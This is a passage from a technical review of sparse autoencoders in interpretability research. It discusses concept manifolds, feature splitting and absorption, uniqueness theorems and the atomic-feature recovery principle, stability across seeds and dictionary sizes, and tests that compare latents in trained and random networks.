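Researchers call curved, low-dimensional structures of this kind manifolds. In the April 2026 paper *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues report finding them in Llama 3.1 8B for concepts such as age, temperature and colour. They distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In *capture*, a few latents span the whole manifold and are active together everywhere on it. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold. In *dilution*, many latents overlap, and no small set of them is enough to represent the manifold.

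Sparsity affects whether an SAE captures, shatters or dilutes a manifold. In one experiment, TopK SAEs were trained on artificial activations built from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. With fewer, they shattered the manifolds, and with more, they diluted them.

None of the five SAE designs tested in Llama, including TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, achieved compact capture. On average, the SAEs needed many more latents to reconstruct a manifold than it has dimensions. Among the latents for years, some responded to the same final digit in every decade, while others responded to particular decades. The designs also divided the space around the weekdays differently. TopK latents covered regions separated by angle, and L1 latents covered regions with flat boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues would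 predict.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain why SAEs differ between seeds, as in the circle example. They also tried to recover whole manifolds by grouping latents after training. Grouping by decoder similarity, as Engels and colleagues had done, did not clearly separate latents for colours, days and temperatures. Grouping latents by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other worked better, and revealed an unexpected manifold for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. But Bhalla and colleagues consider this a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups unreliable.

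### Why the L1 penalty favours fragments

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain why SAEs break up multidimensional features. Suppose that a feature varies freely in $d$ dimensions, contributes a vector of length $t$, and may use only $k$ latents at a time, with $k$ smaller than $d$. To keep the length of the error below $\varepsilon$, an SAE needs at least

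$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

latents, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle with one active latent, $d = 2$ and $k = 1$, so halving the error length doubles the bound. This agrees with the table above, where doubling the number of latents cuts the *squared* error fourfold. For a six-dimensional feature with one active latent, halving the error length multiplies the bound by 32.

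If $k$ is at least $d$, then $d$ directions are enough, provided that activations can be negative as well as positive. But Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding more still lowers the L1 objective. On the circle, with ordinary non-negative activations, four latents along two perpendicular axes can reconstruct every point perfectly, using at most two at a time. A point at 45° needs a strength of 0.71 from each of two latents, for a penalty of 1.41. Averaged over the circle, the penalty is 1.27. With 12 latents, each point can use the two latents nearest to it, and the average penalty falls to 1.02, although reconstruction is no better. As the number of latents grows, neighbouring ones become nearly parallel.

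The same reduction in loss favours a combined latent for blue squares. In that case the diagonal latent fuses two separate features, whereas here it breaks one feature into pieces. Both lower the loss in the same way, so an analyst can't use the loss to determine which has happened.

The proof covers an idealised case in which activations are spread evenly over a sphere and each input gets the best possible latent activations. It shows that a larger, more fragmented dictionary has a lower loss, but not that training always finds one. Dalili and Mahdavi say that their result doesn't extend to other ways of enforcing sparsity, such as TopK, so the dilution seen in TopK SAEs may have another cause.

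### Latents that are subspaces

To address feature splitting, Dalili and Mahdavi make each dictionary entry a small subspace instead of a single direction. Their subspace-aware SAE divides its decoder directions into blocks and keeps the few blocks with the largest overall activation. Because the sparsity limit applies to blocks, using several directions within one block doesn't count against it, which removes the incentive to split a feature. A separate penalty discourages unnecessary dimensions within each block. They prove that, in an idealised model with one feature, the best solution represents the whole feature in a single block.

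The results are less clear-cut for real features. In Mistral 7B, an ordinary SAE used 12 main latents for the months, while the subspace-aware SAE used two main blocks, one of which contained the complete ring of months in calendar order. But eight of its blocks responded to month names, and the two main ones accounted for only 67% of the activity across all eight.

The new design also reduces absorption. An earlier version of the paper gives an absorption rate of 0.046 for GPT-2, compared with 0.114 for a TopK SAE with the same training budget. But its reconstruction is slightly worse, explaining 98.9% of the variance instead of 99.3%. That version also describes a six-direction block that responds to days, months, years and seasons, for which ordinary SAEs had used 35 latents. The block could be a sensible consolidation of those latents, or it may have merged several features because it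 had enough directions to represent them together.

A similar design, the block-sparse featurizer, comes from *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which assumes that activations are sums of points from a few low-dimensional regions. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested it on artificial data with 64 straight and 64 curved features. The best block for a feature explained 77% of its variance on average, compared with 36% for the best latent of an ordinary SAE. A single latent can't reconstruct a curve, so this comparison favours blocks. Grouping the SAE's latents after training raised its score to at most 65%, or 59% when the features were correlated, while the blocks' score stayed at 77%.

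Blocks don't eliminate splitting or differences between seeds. Across ten seeds, a single block nearly always recovered straight lines, spheres, helices and tori, but other shapes sometimes split between two blocks, even when there were as many blocks as features. A rule that stops overlapping blocks from being active together raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 77% to 90%. In two real vision models, most features were still spread over several blocks.

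The analyst also has to choose how many dimensions each block has. When every block had three dimensions, a single block sometimes absorbed up to three unrelated straight features. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, hoping that training would match each feature to a block of the right size. The correct matching would have had a lower loss, but none of their four training methods found it.

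Even if a block has the right size, the axes within it are arbitrary. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out that rotating them, with a matching change to the encoder, leaves the subspace, the reconstruction and each block's overall activation unchanged. A block can show that the months lie in a particular plane, but the analyst still has to work out from examples where January is and in which direction the months follow one another.

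## Could there be one correct set of features that each dictionary recovers in part?

Dictionaries of different sizes, seeds and designs give different lists of features for the same model. This would happen if there were no correct list, but also if there were one and each dictionary recovered only part of it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue for the second possibility in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They call the entries of the correct list atomic features and prove that, under certain assumptions, no other list describes the model as efficiently. Their work builds on older results about when data have only one sparse decomposition.

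### When is a sparse decomposition unique?

Researchers used sparse dictionaries on images and sounds long before language models, and different algorithms often found similar entries. Hillar and Sommer (2011) asked when the data allow only one dictionary, in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* They assumed that every data point is a sum of at most $k$ of $m$ fixed directions, with varying strengths, and that the researcher sees only the sums.

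Uniqueness then requires two things. The first is the spark condition, which says that two different combinations of up to $k$ directions never give the same vector. A dictionary with separate directions for "blue", "square" and "blue square" fails it for $k = 2$, because the first two together can give the same vector as the third alone. Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries can fit the data well without determining which latents should be active. The second is diverse data, which means that for every possible set of $k$ directions, the sample has enough points that use that set at different strengths.

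If both hold, any other dictionary that reproduces the data exactly with at most $k$ active entries has the same directions, up to order and scale. The case $k = 2$ shows why. Points that combine "blue" and "square" span a plane. Another dictionary must also reproduce each of these points with at most two entries. With enough points, many must use the same two entries, so those entries span the same plane. The same argument applies to "blue" and "circle". The two planes meet only in the line along the blue direction, so the other dictionary must also have an entry along that line.

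With random strengths, the proof needs $k+1$ data points for each set of $k$ directions. A dictionary with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time, has about $10^{180}$ such sets. Hillar and Sommer note that much less data is often enough in computer experiments, but no theorem covers SAEs at a realistic scale.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, relaxed the conditions. Their version allows for noise, and as few as $m$ different sets can be enough, although each set still needs a huge number of points. It also covers dictionaries that are too large. If each true direction appears in $r$ of the sets and the learned dictionary has $\overline{m}$ entries instead of $m$, the theorem guarantees that it contains at least

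$$m - (r-1)(\overline{m} - m)$$

of the true directions. With 100 true directions, 110 entries and $r = 2$, at least 90 are correct. Some upper limit on the size is unavoidable, since a dictionary with one entry per data point always fits.

These theorems are difficult to apply to a trained SAE. Checking the spark condition is NP-hard. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a proof that a TopK SAE with zero reconstruction error and exact sparsity would satisfy the condition, but real SAEs always have some error. The theorems also don't guarantee that training will find the unique dictionary, only that no other dictionary fits as well.

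### Why a smaller dictionary needs twice as many active latents

The classical results compare dictionaries of a known size. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so Peng and colleagues ask what happens when the size and the number of active latents can both vary. They start from a postulate, a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. For every input $x$, the model's representation is

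$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,\mathbf{a}_i$$

with at most $K$ of the $M$ strengths $z_i(x)$ above zero and none below. The directions $\mathbf{a}_i$ must also satisfy a stronger form of the spark condition, so that different sparse combinations give clearly different vectors. The same three researchers had shown in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) that one layer can hold exponentially more features than it has neurons and still leave them easy for later layers to read, so a limited number of dimensions doesn't rule the postulate out.

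They also need a condition called richness. For every set of $K$ features, there must be inputs that use only those features, at strengths that vary freely. Suppose a model represents blue squares by activating "blue" and "square" at equal strength every time. A single "blue square" latent can then reproduce every blue square, because the strengths lie on one line. If the two strengths vary independently, no finite list of directions used one at a time can reproduce every blue square.

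Given the postulate and richness, Peng and colleagues prove that any dictionary that reproduces every representation exactly must activate at least $K$ latents on some input. If it has $M$ latents and never activates more than $K$ at once, it must be the atomic dictionary. Such a dictionary can have fewer than $M$ latents, but it must then activate at least $2K$ of them on some input.

The simplest case has $K = 1$ and three features pointing east, north and north-east. Two latents, east and north, can reproduce all three features, but north-east requires both latents.

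The general proof uses the same kind of sharing. By richness, a rival dictionary must build each feature from a fixed set of latents. If it has fewer latents than there are features, some features must share latents. Peng and colleagues then link $2K + 1$ features into a tree, where each of the $2K$ links is a different latent that helps build both features it joins. The features in any tree can be split into two groups so that every link runs from one group to the other. The smaller group has at most $K$ features, but all $2K$ links touch it, so building its features takes at least $2K$ latents. Some input contains all of those features, so the rival must use at least $2K$ latents on it.

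A second theorem shows that a dictionary can need many more active latents if the directions are placed at random. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary that is 10% too small would sometimes need at least 308, even if $K$ is 10.

Both theorems assume richness, which requires inputs for every combination of $K$ features. Real features are unlikely to satisfy this in full, because some exclude each other, such as "written entirely in Arabic" and "written entirely in Korean", and some imply others, as "lion" implies "starts with L". The postulate itself may also be false. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) proves uniqueness from a different definition of atoms, which uses its own measure of the angle between directions, so a proof of uniqueness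 doesn't show which definition is right for a language model.

### The recovery principle

Real SAEs are probably too small to hold every feature, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues' main result, the recovery principle, covers such dictionaries. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, with the features in order from most to least frequent. For a dictionary with $m$ latents, let

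$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

be the total frequency of all the features after the $m$-th. The theorem says that the dictionary recovers every feature with

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. Recovery means that some latent has nearly the same direction as the feature, and that some latent is active on nearly the same inputs.

The dictionary must use the correct number of active latents, $K$, and its error must be within a constant factor of the best possible. Each input in the data must have exactly $K$ active features. The strengths of these features must vary over the whole range from 0 to 1, and any two features must each regularly appear without the other.

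If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, then $p_i = c/i^2$ and $T(m)$ is about $c/m$. The condition becomes

$$\frac{c}{i^2} \ge \frac{C\,c}{m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad i \le \sqrt{m/C}$$

The number of features that the theorem guarantees grows only as the square root of the dictionary size, so a dictionary must be four times as large to guarantee twice as many. Even if $C$ were 1, the guarantee would cover a shrinking share of the latents:

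| Latents | Features guaranteed if $C = 1$ | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 22 | 4.3% |
| 4,096 | 64 | 1.6% |
| 131,072 | 362 | 0.3% |

More generally, if frequencies fall as $1/i^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ above 1, the guarantee grows as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. Word frequencies fall roughly as $1/i$, and if feature frequencies do too, the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

In practice, $C$ is far larger than 1. It doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$, but it grows extremely fast with $K$. The formulas in the proof give a $C$ above $10^{190}$ for $K = 8$, even with the most favourable values for everything else. Taken literally, the theorem gives no guarantee for any SAE that leaves out features of noticeable frequency.

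Peng and colleagues don't think the bound is tight. They trained SAEs on artificial data with up to 4,096 known features, eight of them active at a time, and the SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect that larger dictionaries will keep the frequent features and add rarer ones, but it doesn't predict how many latents should survive.

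Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has recovered the true features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with known nested features. Their reconstructions were almost perfect, but none recovered the full dictionary. These SAEs had a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed limit on active latents, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

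The difference between a penalty and a limit also affects composition. An L1 penalty encourages the SAE to fuse "blue" and "square", but a limit of $K$ active latents does not, because using one fewer latent doesn't lower the loss. If the limit is below $K$, fusing features can help again, so the choice of limit matters. Dorrell finds that L1 dictionaries can also extract sparse, independent features stably, but that two features which are never inactive together are stable only under an additional geometric condition.

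### Do latents persist as the dictionary grows?

Peng and colleagues tested the pattern on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which search engines can compare with those of other texts. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on nearly 90 million vectors from each model, in nine sizes from 512 to 131,072 latents. They raised the number of active latents from 32 in the smaller dictionaries to 128 in the two largest.

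They call a latent persistent if it has a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of latents were persistent for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron. Matching by activations instead of directions gave 60% and 66%. This is strong evidence against the idea that latents simply keep splitting as the dictionary grows. Dictionary size doesn't explain all the unmatched latents, because retraining the Gemini SAE at the same size with a new seed also left 13% unmatched.

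The percentages are shares of the smaller dictionary. The 2,974 persistent Gemini latents would make up only 2% of the largest dictionary, so most of its latents could still be new, or finer divisions of older ones.

Frequent latents were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. In dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent would be more frequent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. The relationship was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

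The second test varied the training text. The researchers split twelve of their thirteen datasets into those based on Wikipedia and the rest, and separately into two random halves. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on each part and on the full collection. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in the SAE trained on another collection. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions that capture as much variance as possible. At most 15% of its directions matched, and usually only about 1% did.

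So a good part of an SAE's dictionary doesn't depend on which of these texts the analyst chooses, though often more than half of it does. Principal components overlap less, so not every method trained on similar data produces this much overlap. But they are a weak baseline, because they have to be perpendicular and a small change in the data can rotate many of them at once.

An earlier version of the work, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, also predicted that different embedding models would share features. Directions in two models can't be compared, so the researchers correlated the latents' activations on the same texts. About 11,000 latents, or 8% of each dictionary, matched between the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries with a correlation of at least 0.7. One responds to mechanical bearings and another to trade tariffs.

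A latent that persists at every dictionary size tested may not be atomic, because a common combination of features could also keep its own latent at every size, especially if the SAE has too few active latents. Peng and colleagues also use the latents of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms when they break down the latents of smaller dictionaries. For example, one latent that shares its dictionary with 4,096 others responds to the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers. They approximate its direction with 17 latents from the largest dictionary, including one for each of these meanings.

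Leask and colleagues' results suggested the reverse, since their meta-SAE decomposed the "Einstein" latent of a large dictionary into broader parts. Both decompositions can be accurate, because each only shows that one set of directions can approximate another. Deciding which set is more basic requires other evidence. The "transform" latent mixes unrelated meanings, which is a good reason to prefer the larger dictionary in that case, but that reason doesn't apply to the "Einstein" latent.

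Embedding models also differ from the models in most SAE research. Their vectors are final outputs that summarise a whole text, while the residual stream holds intermediate results for each token. Peng and colleagues leave residual streams for future work.

### Broad latents that disappear and return

In the third test, Peng and colleagues checked whether a large enough dictionary has latents for both broad and narrow categories. They used three hierarchies with known answers: the first letter and first two letters of English words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they chose the single latent that best identified it on half of the data, then tested that latent on the other half. At every level of each hierarchy, the average F1 score was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries.

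Some broad latents got worse before they got better. The table gives the share of test words on which Gemini's best latent for "starts with a" was active:

| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of these words, as happens in absorption. The dictionary with 131,072 latents had both the narrow latents and a broad one that covered nearly all of the words.

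Peng and colleagues explain this with an example in which a model represents a cat as "pet" plus "cat" and a dog as "pet" plus "dog". If the SAE has one latent for pets, it learns a mixture of all three directions that is active on both animals. With two, it learns "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", and no latent covers all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately.

The example doesn't include a reason for training to produce the last step. If "pet" and "cat" are always equally strong, the two combined latents reconstruct the input perfectly, with one active latent instead of two. The third latent helps only if the strengths vary separately. For instance, if each is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a combined latent leaves an average squared error of about 0.08, which separate latents would remove. The SAE's sparsity constraint must also be loose enough to allow a second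 active latent.

That second requirement seems to explain the results for "a". When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries 128 active latents, as many as the largest ones had, the temporary loss disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents, which agrees with *Sparse but Wrong*. The largest dictionary in the original comparison also had four times as many active latents as the one with 2,048 latents, so the comparison can't show that the extra latents brought the broad latent back.

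Increasing the number of active latents doesn't help on every measure. In dictionaries of 4,096 latents, raising it from 32 to 128 reduced the persistent share from 73% to 59% for Gemini and from 69% to 64% for Nemotron. In the theory, $K$ is a fixed property of the model's representation, so one value should suit every dictionary size. But in these experiments, the value that preserved the broad latents reduced the persistent share in most of the smaller dictionaries.

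The "a" example also shows that the first test, which matches directions, can miss absorption entirely. The "a" latent at 131,072 still points in mostly the same direction as the one at 2,048, so it would probably count as persistent, even though it misses three quarters of the "ab" words.

The third test was favourable in some ways. The researchers embedded each word on its own, so its spelling didn't compete with the meaning of surrounding text. For cities, they embedded questions such as "what continent is Paris in", because without the question no dictionary could reliably identify the continent. The result shows that large dictionaries can hold several levels of a hierarchy, but they may not do so for ordinary text.

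### What stays fixed when features are nested

Nested features break the assumption that each feature regularly appears without any given other one. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a separate version of the recovery principle for families with one broad feature and two narrow ones. It guarantees latents that are active on the right inputs, but not latents with the right directions. The reason is that, if "lion" occurs only with "starts with L", the same activation can be written in many ways:

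$$z_{\text{L}}\mathbf{w}_{\text{L}} + z_{\text{lion}}\mathbf{w}_{\text{lion}} = (z_{\text{L}} + \lambda z_{\text{lion}})\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{L}} + z_{\text{lion}}\,(\mathbf{w}_{\text{lion}} - \lambda\mathbf{w}_{\text{L}})$$

For any $\lambda$ of zero or more, both latents are active on exactly the same inputs as before, but the direction of the "lion" latent changes. If the two original directions are perpendicular and $\lambda = 2$, the new "lion" direction has a cosine of only 0.45 with the original. Two SAEs could therefore have "lion" latents that are active on exactly the same inputs and still fail the 0.7 test. For nested features, the theory supports a unique list of activation patterns but not of directions.

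Absorption corresponds to a negative $\lambda$. With $\lambda = -1$ and both strengths equal to 1, the broad latent's strength falls to zero on "lion", as in Chanin and colleagues' toy model. Peng and colleagues rule out absorption by assuming that the narrow feature is sometimes stronger than the broad one. When it is, absorption would require the broad latent to have a negative strength. If a model's broad features are always at least as strong as the narrow ones, absorption reconstructs the activations perfectly and the theorem doesn't apply. There seems to be no evidence yet on which case is more common in language models.

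### More shared latents, but a smaller share

Because larger dictionaries overlapped less between seeds, Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs "diverge, rather than converge" as they grow. This looks incompatible with the recovery principle, but Peng and colleagues found the same trend in their own Gemini SAEs:

| Latents | Matched in a second seed | Not matched |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (92%) | 42 |
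| 4,096 | 3,564 (87%) | 532 |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54%) | 14,912 |

As the dictionary grows, the number of matched latents rises but their share falls. When the dictionary grows eightfold, from 4,096 to 32,768 latents, the number of matched latents grows fivefold and the number of unmatched latents grows 28-fold. The recovery principle allows for this because it guarantees only a growing core of frequent features. Part of the drop in share may also come from having more active latents, since the largest of these SAEs had 64 and the others had 32.

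So the two findings are compatible, but the atomic theory also has to explain the unmatched latents. One explanation is that they represent rarer atomic features, which are too numerous for one dictionary, so each run would find a different selection or mix several together. The frequency data partly support this. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, the latents that fired most often recurred in all eight other runs, and the rarest recurred in none. But a significant number of unmatched latents fired more often than latents that every run shared. Lim and colleagues also found that frequency only weakly predicts stability.

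The shared subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found among unstable latents suggest a different explanation. If the model represents something multidimensional in such a subspace, there might be no correct set of directions, and the postulate would be false for that part of the representation. Peng and colleagues reply that atomic features can produce curved structures. They selected twelve latents related to months and showed that the activations of these latents alone reproduce the circular arrangement of dates. This shows that separate latents can describe a circle, but it doesn't rule out that a different set of latents could also describe it.

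The two explanations make different predictions about larger dictionaries. If the unmatched latents are rare atomic features, a concept found with only one seed at 32,768 latents should appear with every seed once the dictionaries are large enough. If they are arbitrary directions in a shared subspace, they should differ between seeds at any size. Peng and colleagues compared seeds only up to 32,768 latents, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

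## How can one tell a feature of the model from a product of the analysis?

Latents can recur across training runs because every run uses the same objective and text, so recurrence doesn't prove that the model has a matching feature. Better evidence comes from outside SAE training, mainly from untrained networks, the effects of latents on a model's output, and the model's weights. Each kind of evidence can reveal some products of the analysis, but none has yet identified a single correct dictionary.

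### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has no learned features, so it shows how well an SAE can score without finding any.

Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer transformer, which keeps the individual values but destroys their arrangement. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX documents or code, and the researchers couldn't make sense of these latents. The researchers concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

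A larger experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used the descriptions to predict whether the tokens highlighted in new passages were the ones that activate the latent. In many settings, the prediction scores and the SAEs' reconstruction errors were similar for trained and random models.

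A control helps to explain the high scores. When the researchers gave a token a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores fell to around chance. An ordinary random network scrambles the same token in much the same way every time. A latent can therefore respond to "nature" wherever it occurs, and the description "the word 'nature'" will predict its activations very well.

Sparse structure in the input can survive the scrambling too. If the input is a sparse sum $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

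$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

This is a sum with the same sparse strengths $\mathbf{z}$ but new directions. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may also make activations sparser than their inputs. They leave open which effect matters more.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Both experiments found latents for single tokens in random networks. Bricken and colleagues set these aside and asked whether the remaining latents made sense, whereas single-token latents count fully toward an average score. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. Model size also matters. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively poorly, which fits the one-layer result, and the gap between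 random and trained models narrowed as the models grew.

The choice of layer may also have contributed. Heap and colleagues used the residual stream, which carries each token's own vector forward, while Bricken and colleagues used neuron outputs.

Heap and colleagues conclude only that these scores don't show that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, which may still be true. Recurrence distinguishes the two better, since few latents recurred when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random copy of GPT-2.

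### Changing a latent and watching the output

An SAE is trained only on activations, not on what the rest of the model does with them. So if a latent that activates on Arabic script also makes the model predict Arabic script, SAE training can't have built in that agreement. Bricken and colleagues checked for this agreement in three ways.

One can read a latent's effect from the weights. In a one-layer model, the latent's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ passes through an output matrix, a normalisation step and a final matrix that gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. With a linear approximation $N$ of the normalisation, the latent changes the logits in proportion to

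$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_i = W_{\text{vocab}}\,N\,W_{\text{out}}\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The tokens with the highest values for the Arabic latent were mostly pieces of Arabic characters. For a larger test, the researchers had Claude read a description of a latent or neuron and predict which tokens it promotes. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The formula could mislead if the latent's effect is tiny in practice, or if the latent is active only where other latents make those tokens very unlikely. The researchers therefore also subtracted latents' contributions from the activations and measured how the model's predictions changed. This shows whether the model relies on a latent's contribution in ordinary text.

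Finally, they fixed a latent at a high value and had the model generate text. In one example, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the Arabic latent at the highest value they had observed. The text matched their interpretations of the latents. This shows that a latent is sufficient to produce an effect, though perhaps at a strength that doesn't occur naturally in that context.

These tests give good evidence that a latent's direction matters to the model, but they don't select a dictionary size. The general latent for "the" in mathematics and the narrower one for "the" in machine learning both promote fitting words. Linearity suggests why. If the broad latent's direction is a weighted sum of narrower directions, $\mathbf{d} = \sum_j c_j \mathbf{d}_j$, and $M$ stands for the product of the three matrices above, then

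$$M\mathbf{d} = \sum_j c_j\, M\mathbf{d}_j$$

The broad latent's effect is the same weighted sum of the narrow latents' effects. Words that all the narrow latents promote will stand out, and more specialised words will tend to average out. A broad latent can therefore pass because the narrow latents would pass, or vice versa.

The effects of a whole dictionary don't identify a natural size at which to stop either. Replacing the neuron outputs with the reconstruction from 4,096 latents preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text, while using 131,072 latents and a suitable sparsity penalty preserved 94.5%. A latent with gaps caused by absorption can also pass a test of its effects, because its effects on the words that do activate it are genuine.

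### Activations don't show what later layers read

Two networks can have identical early layers but use their activations differently. For example, the next layer might respond separately to blue things and to square things in one network, but only to blue squares in the other. The early activations are the same on every input, so an SAE trained on them in the same way will learn the same dictionary for both networks, although the networks use different variables. No method that uses only these activations can tell the networks apart.

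This is a sound argument against treating an SAE's dictionary as proof of what a model uses, but activations still provide some evidence. Training adjusts the early and late layers together, so the early layers will probably arrange information in a way that suits the later ones. Two trained networks with identical early layers and very different later ones would be unusual.

A different problem arises when a model uses overlapping variables. Suppose it represents a cat as the sum of three directions, for "furry", "small" and "tame". One part of the next layer might respond only to "furry", while another responds to the combination of all three and so detects cats. The model then uses both "furry" and "cat". But an SAE has to reconstruct the activation as a sum of directions. It can use either the three attributes or a cat direction, but using all of them at full strength would count the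 attributes twice.

If this happens in real models, the full set of variables that a model uses need not be a dictionary for its activations. The "Einstein" latent and the broader meta-latents that Leask and colleagues decomposed it into could both correspond to variables that GPT-2 uses. It would then be a mistake to ask which of them is the correct decomposition.

### Training on effects and taking the weights apart

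One response is to train the SAE on the model's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, insert the reconstruction into the model, run the remaining layers, and compare the resulting predictions with the original ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\mathbf{x})\,\Vert\,p(\hat{\mathbf{x}})\big) + \lambda\,S(\mathbf{z})$$

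Here $p(\mathbf{x})$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token when it runs on the original activation, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the second set of probabilities differs from the first. The SAE no longer has to use latents to represent parts of the activation that don't affect the output. These end-to-end SAEs preserved as much of the model's performance as ordinary SAEs, with fewer latents in total and fewer active at once.

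An end-to-end SAE might get the right output by sending information through later layers in a way the model normally doesn't, so Braun and colleagues also trained a version that has to reproduce the activations of later layers. Neither version removes the incentive to fuse features, because a single latent for blue squares reproduces the activation exactly and has a lower sparsity penalty than separate latents for blue and square.

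Other researchers try to simplify the computation between latents. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Farnik, Lawson and colleagues train one SAE on the input of a feedforward layer and another on its output. They add a penalty on the derivatives

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial z^{\text{out}}_i}{\partial z^{\text{in}}_j}$$

so that each output latent depends on only a few input latents. They could make these dependencies sparser in trained models than in models with random weights. The method therefore picks up something about learned computation that the description scores miss, though the SAEs still have a width and a sparsity level that the analyst chooses.

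Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads one direction, $\mathbf{v}_c$, and writes another, $\mathbf{u}_c$. For every input, the method estimates which pieces matter and turns the others down by random amounts. Training favours sets of pieces where this barely changes the output and only a few pieces matter for each input. In toy models, the method recovered mechanisms the researchers already knew. Christensen and Riggs (2025) extended it to GPT-2 small in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* and found pieces related to golf and basketball.

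Parameter decomposition splits a model into pieces that must add up to its weights, so an analyst can't add near-copies of a piece as freely as they can add latents to an SAE. This is an advantage over SAEs because it ties the decomposition to the model's computation. But many sets of pieces have the same sum, and which set the method returns depends on how many pieces the analyst allows and how heavily they penalise using them. The analyst therefore still has some freedom, though less than with an SAE.

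### Testing latents for false discoveries

Anyone who checks thousands of latents for a link with some property will find a few links by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies a statistical method that limits the expected share of reported links that are false.

The test used an SAE with 32,768 latents on Pythia 70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, which people had labelled as positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation and built an artificial copy of each, called a knockoff. The knockoffs imitate the correlations among the real latents but carry no extra information about the label. A classifier then had to predict the label from all 1,024 variables. Each latent's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight:

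$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

A latent with no link to the label should do worse than its knockoff about as often as it does better. The number of latents with very negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many got very positive scores by chance. With a target of 10% false discoveries, the cut-off was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. For 129 to pass, at most 11 could have scores of −0.158 or lower.

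Enkhbayar describes the 129 latents as genuine and most of the others as noise or spurious correlations, but the test only measures whether a latent helps to predict a review's sentiment once the other latents are known. A latent that detected Arabic script perfectly would fail. The labels come from people, and the test never changes the model's activations, so even a latent that passes may play no part in how the model judges sentiment.

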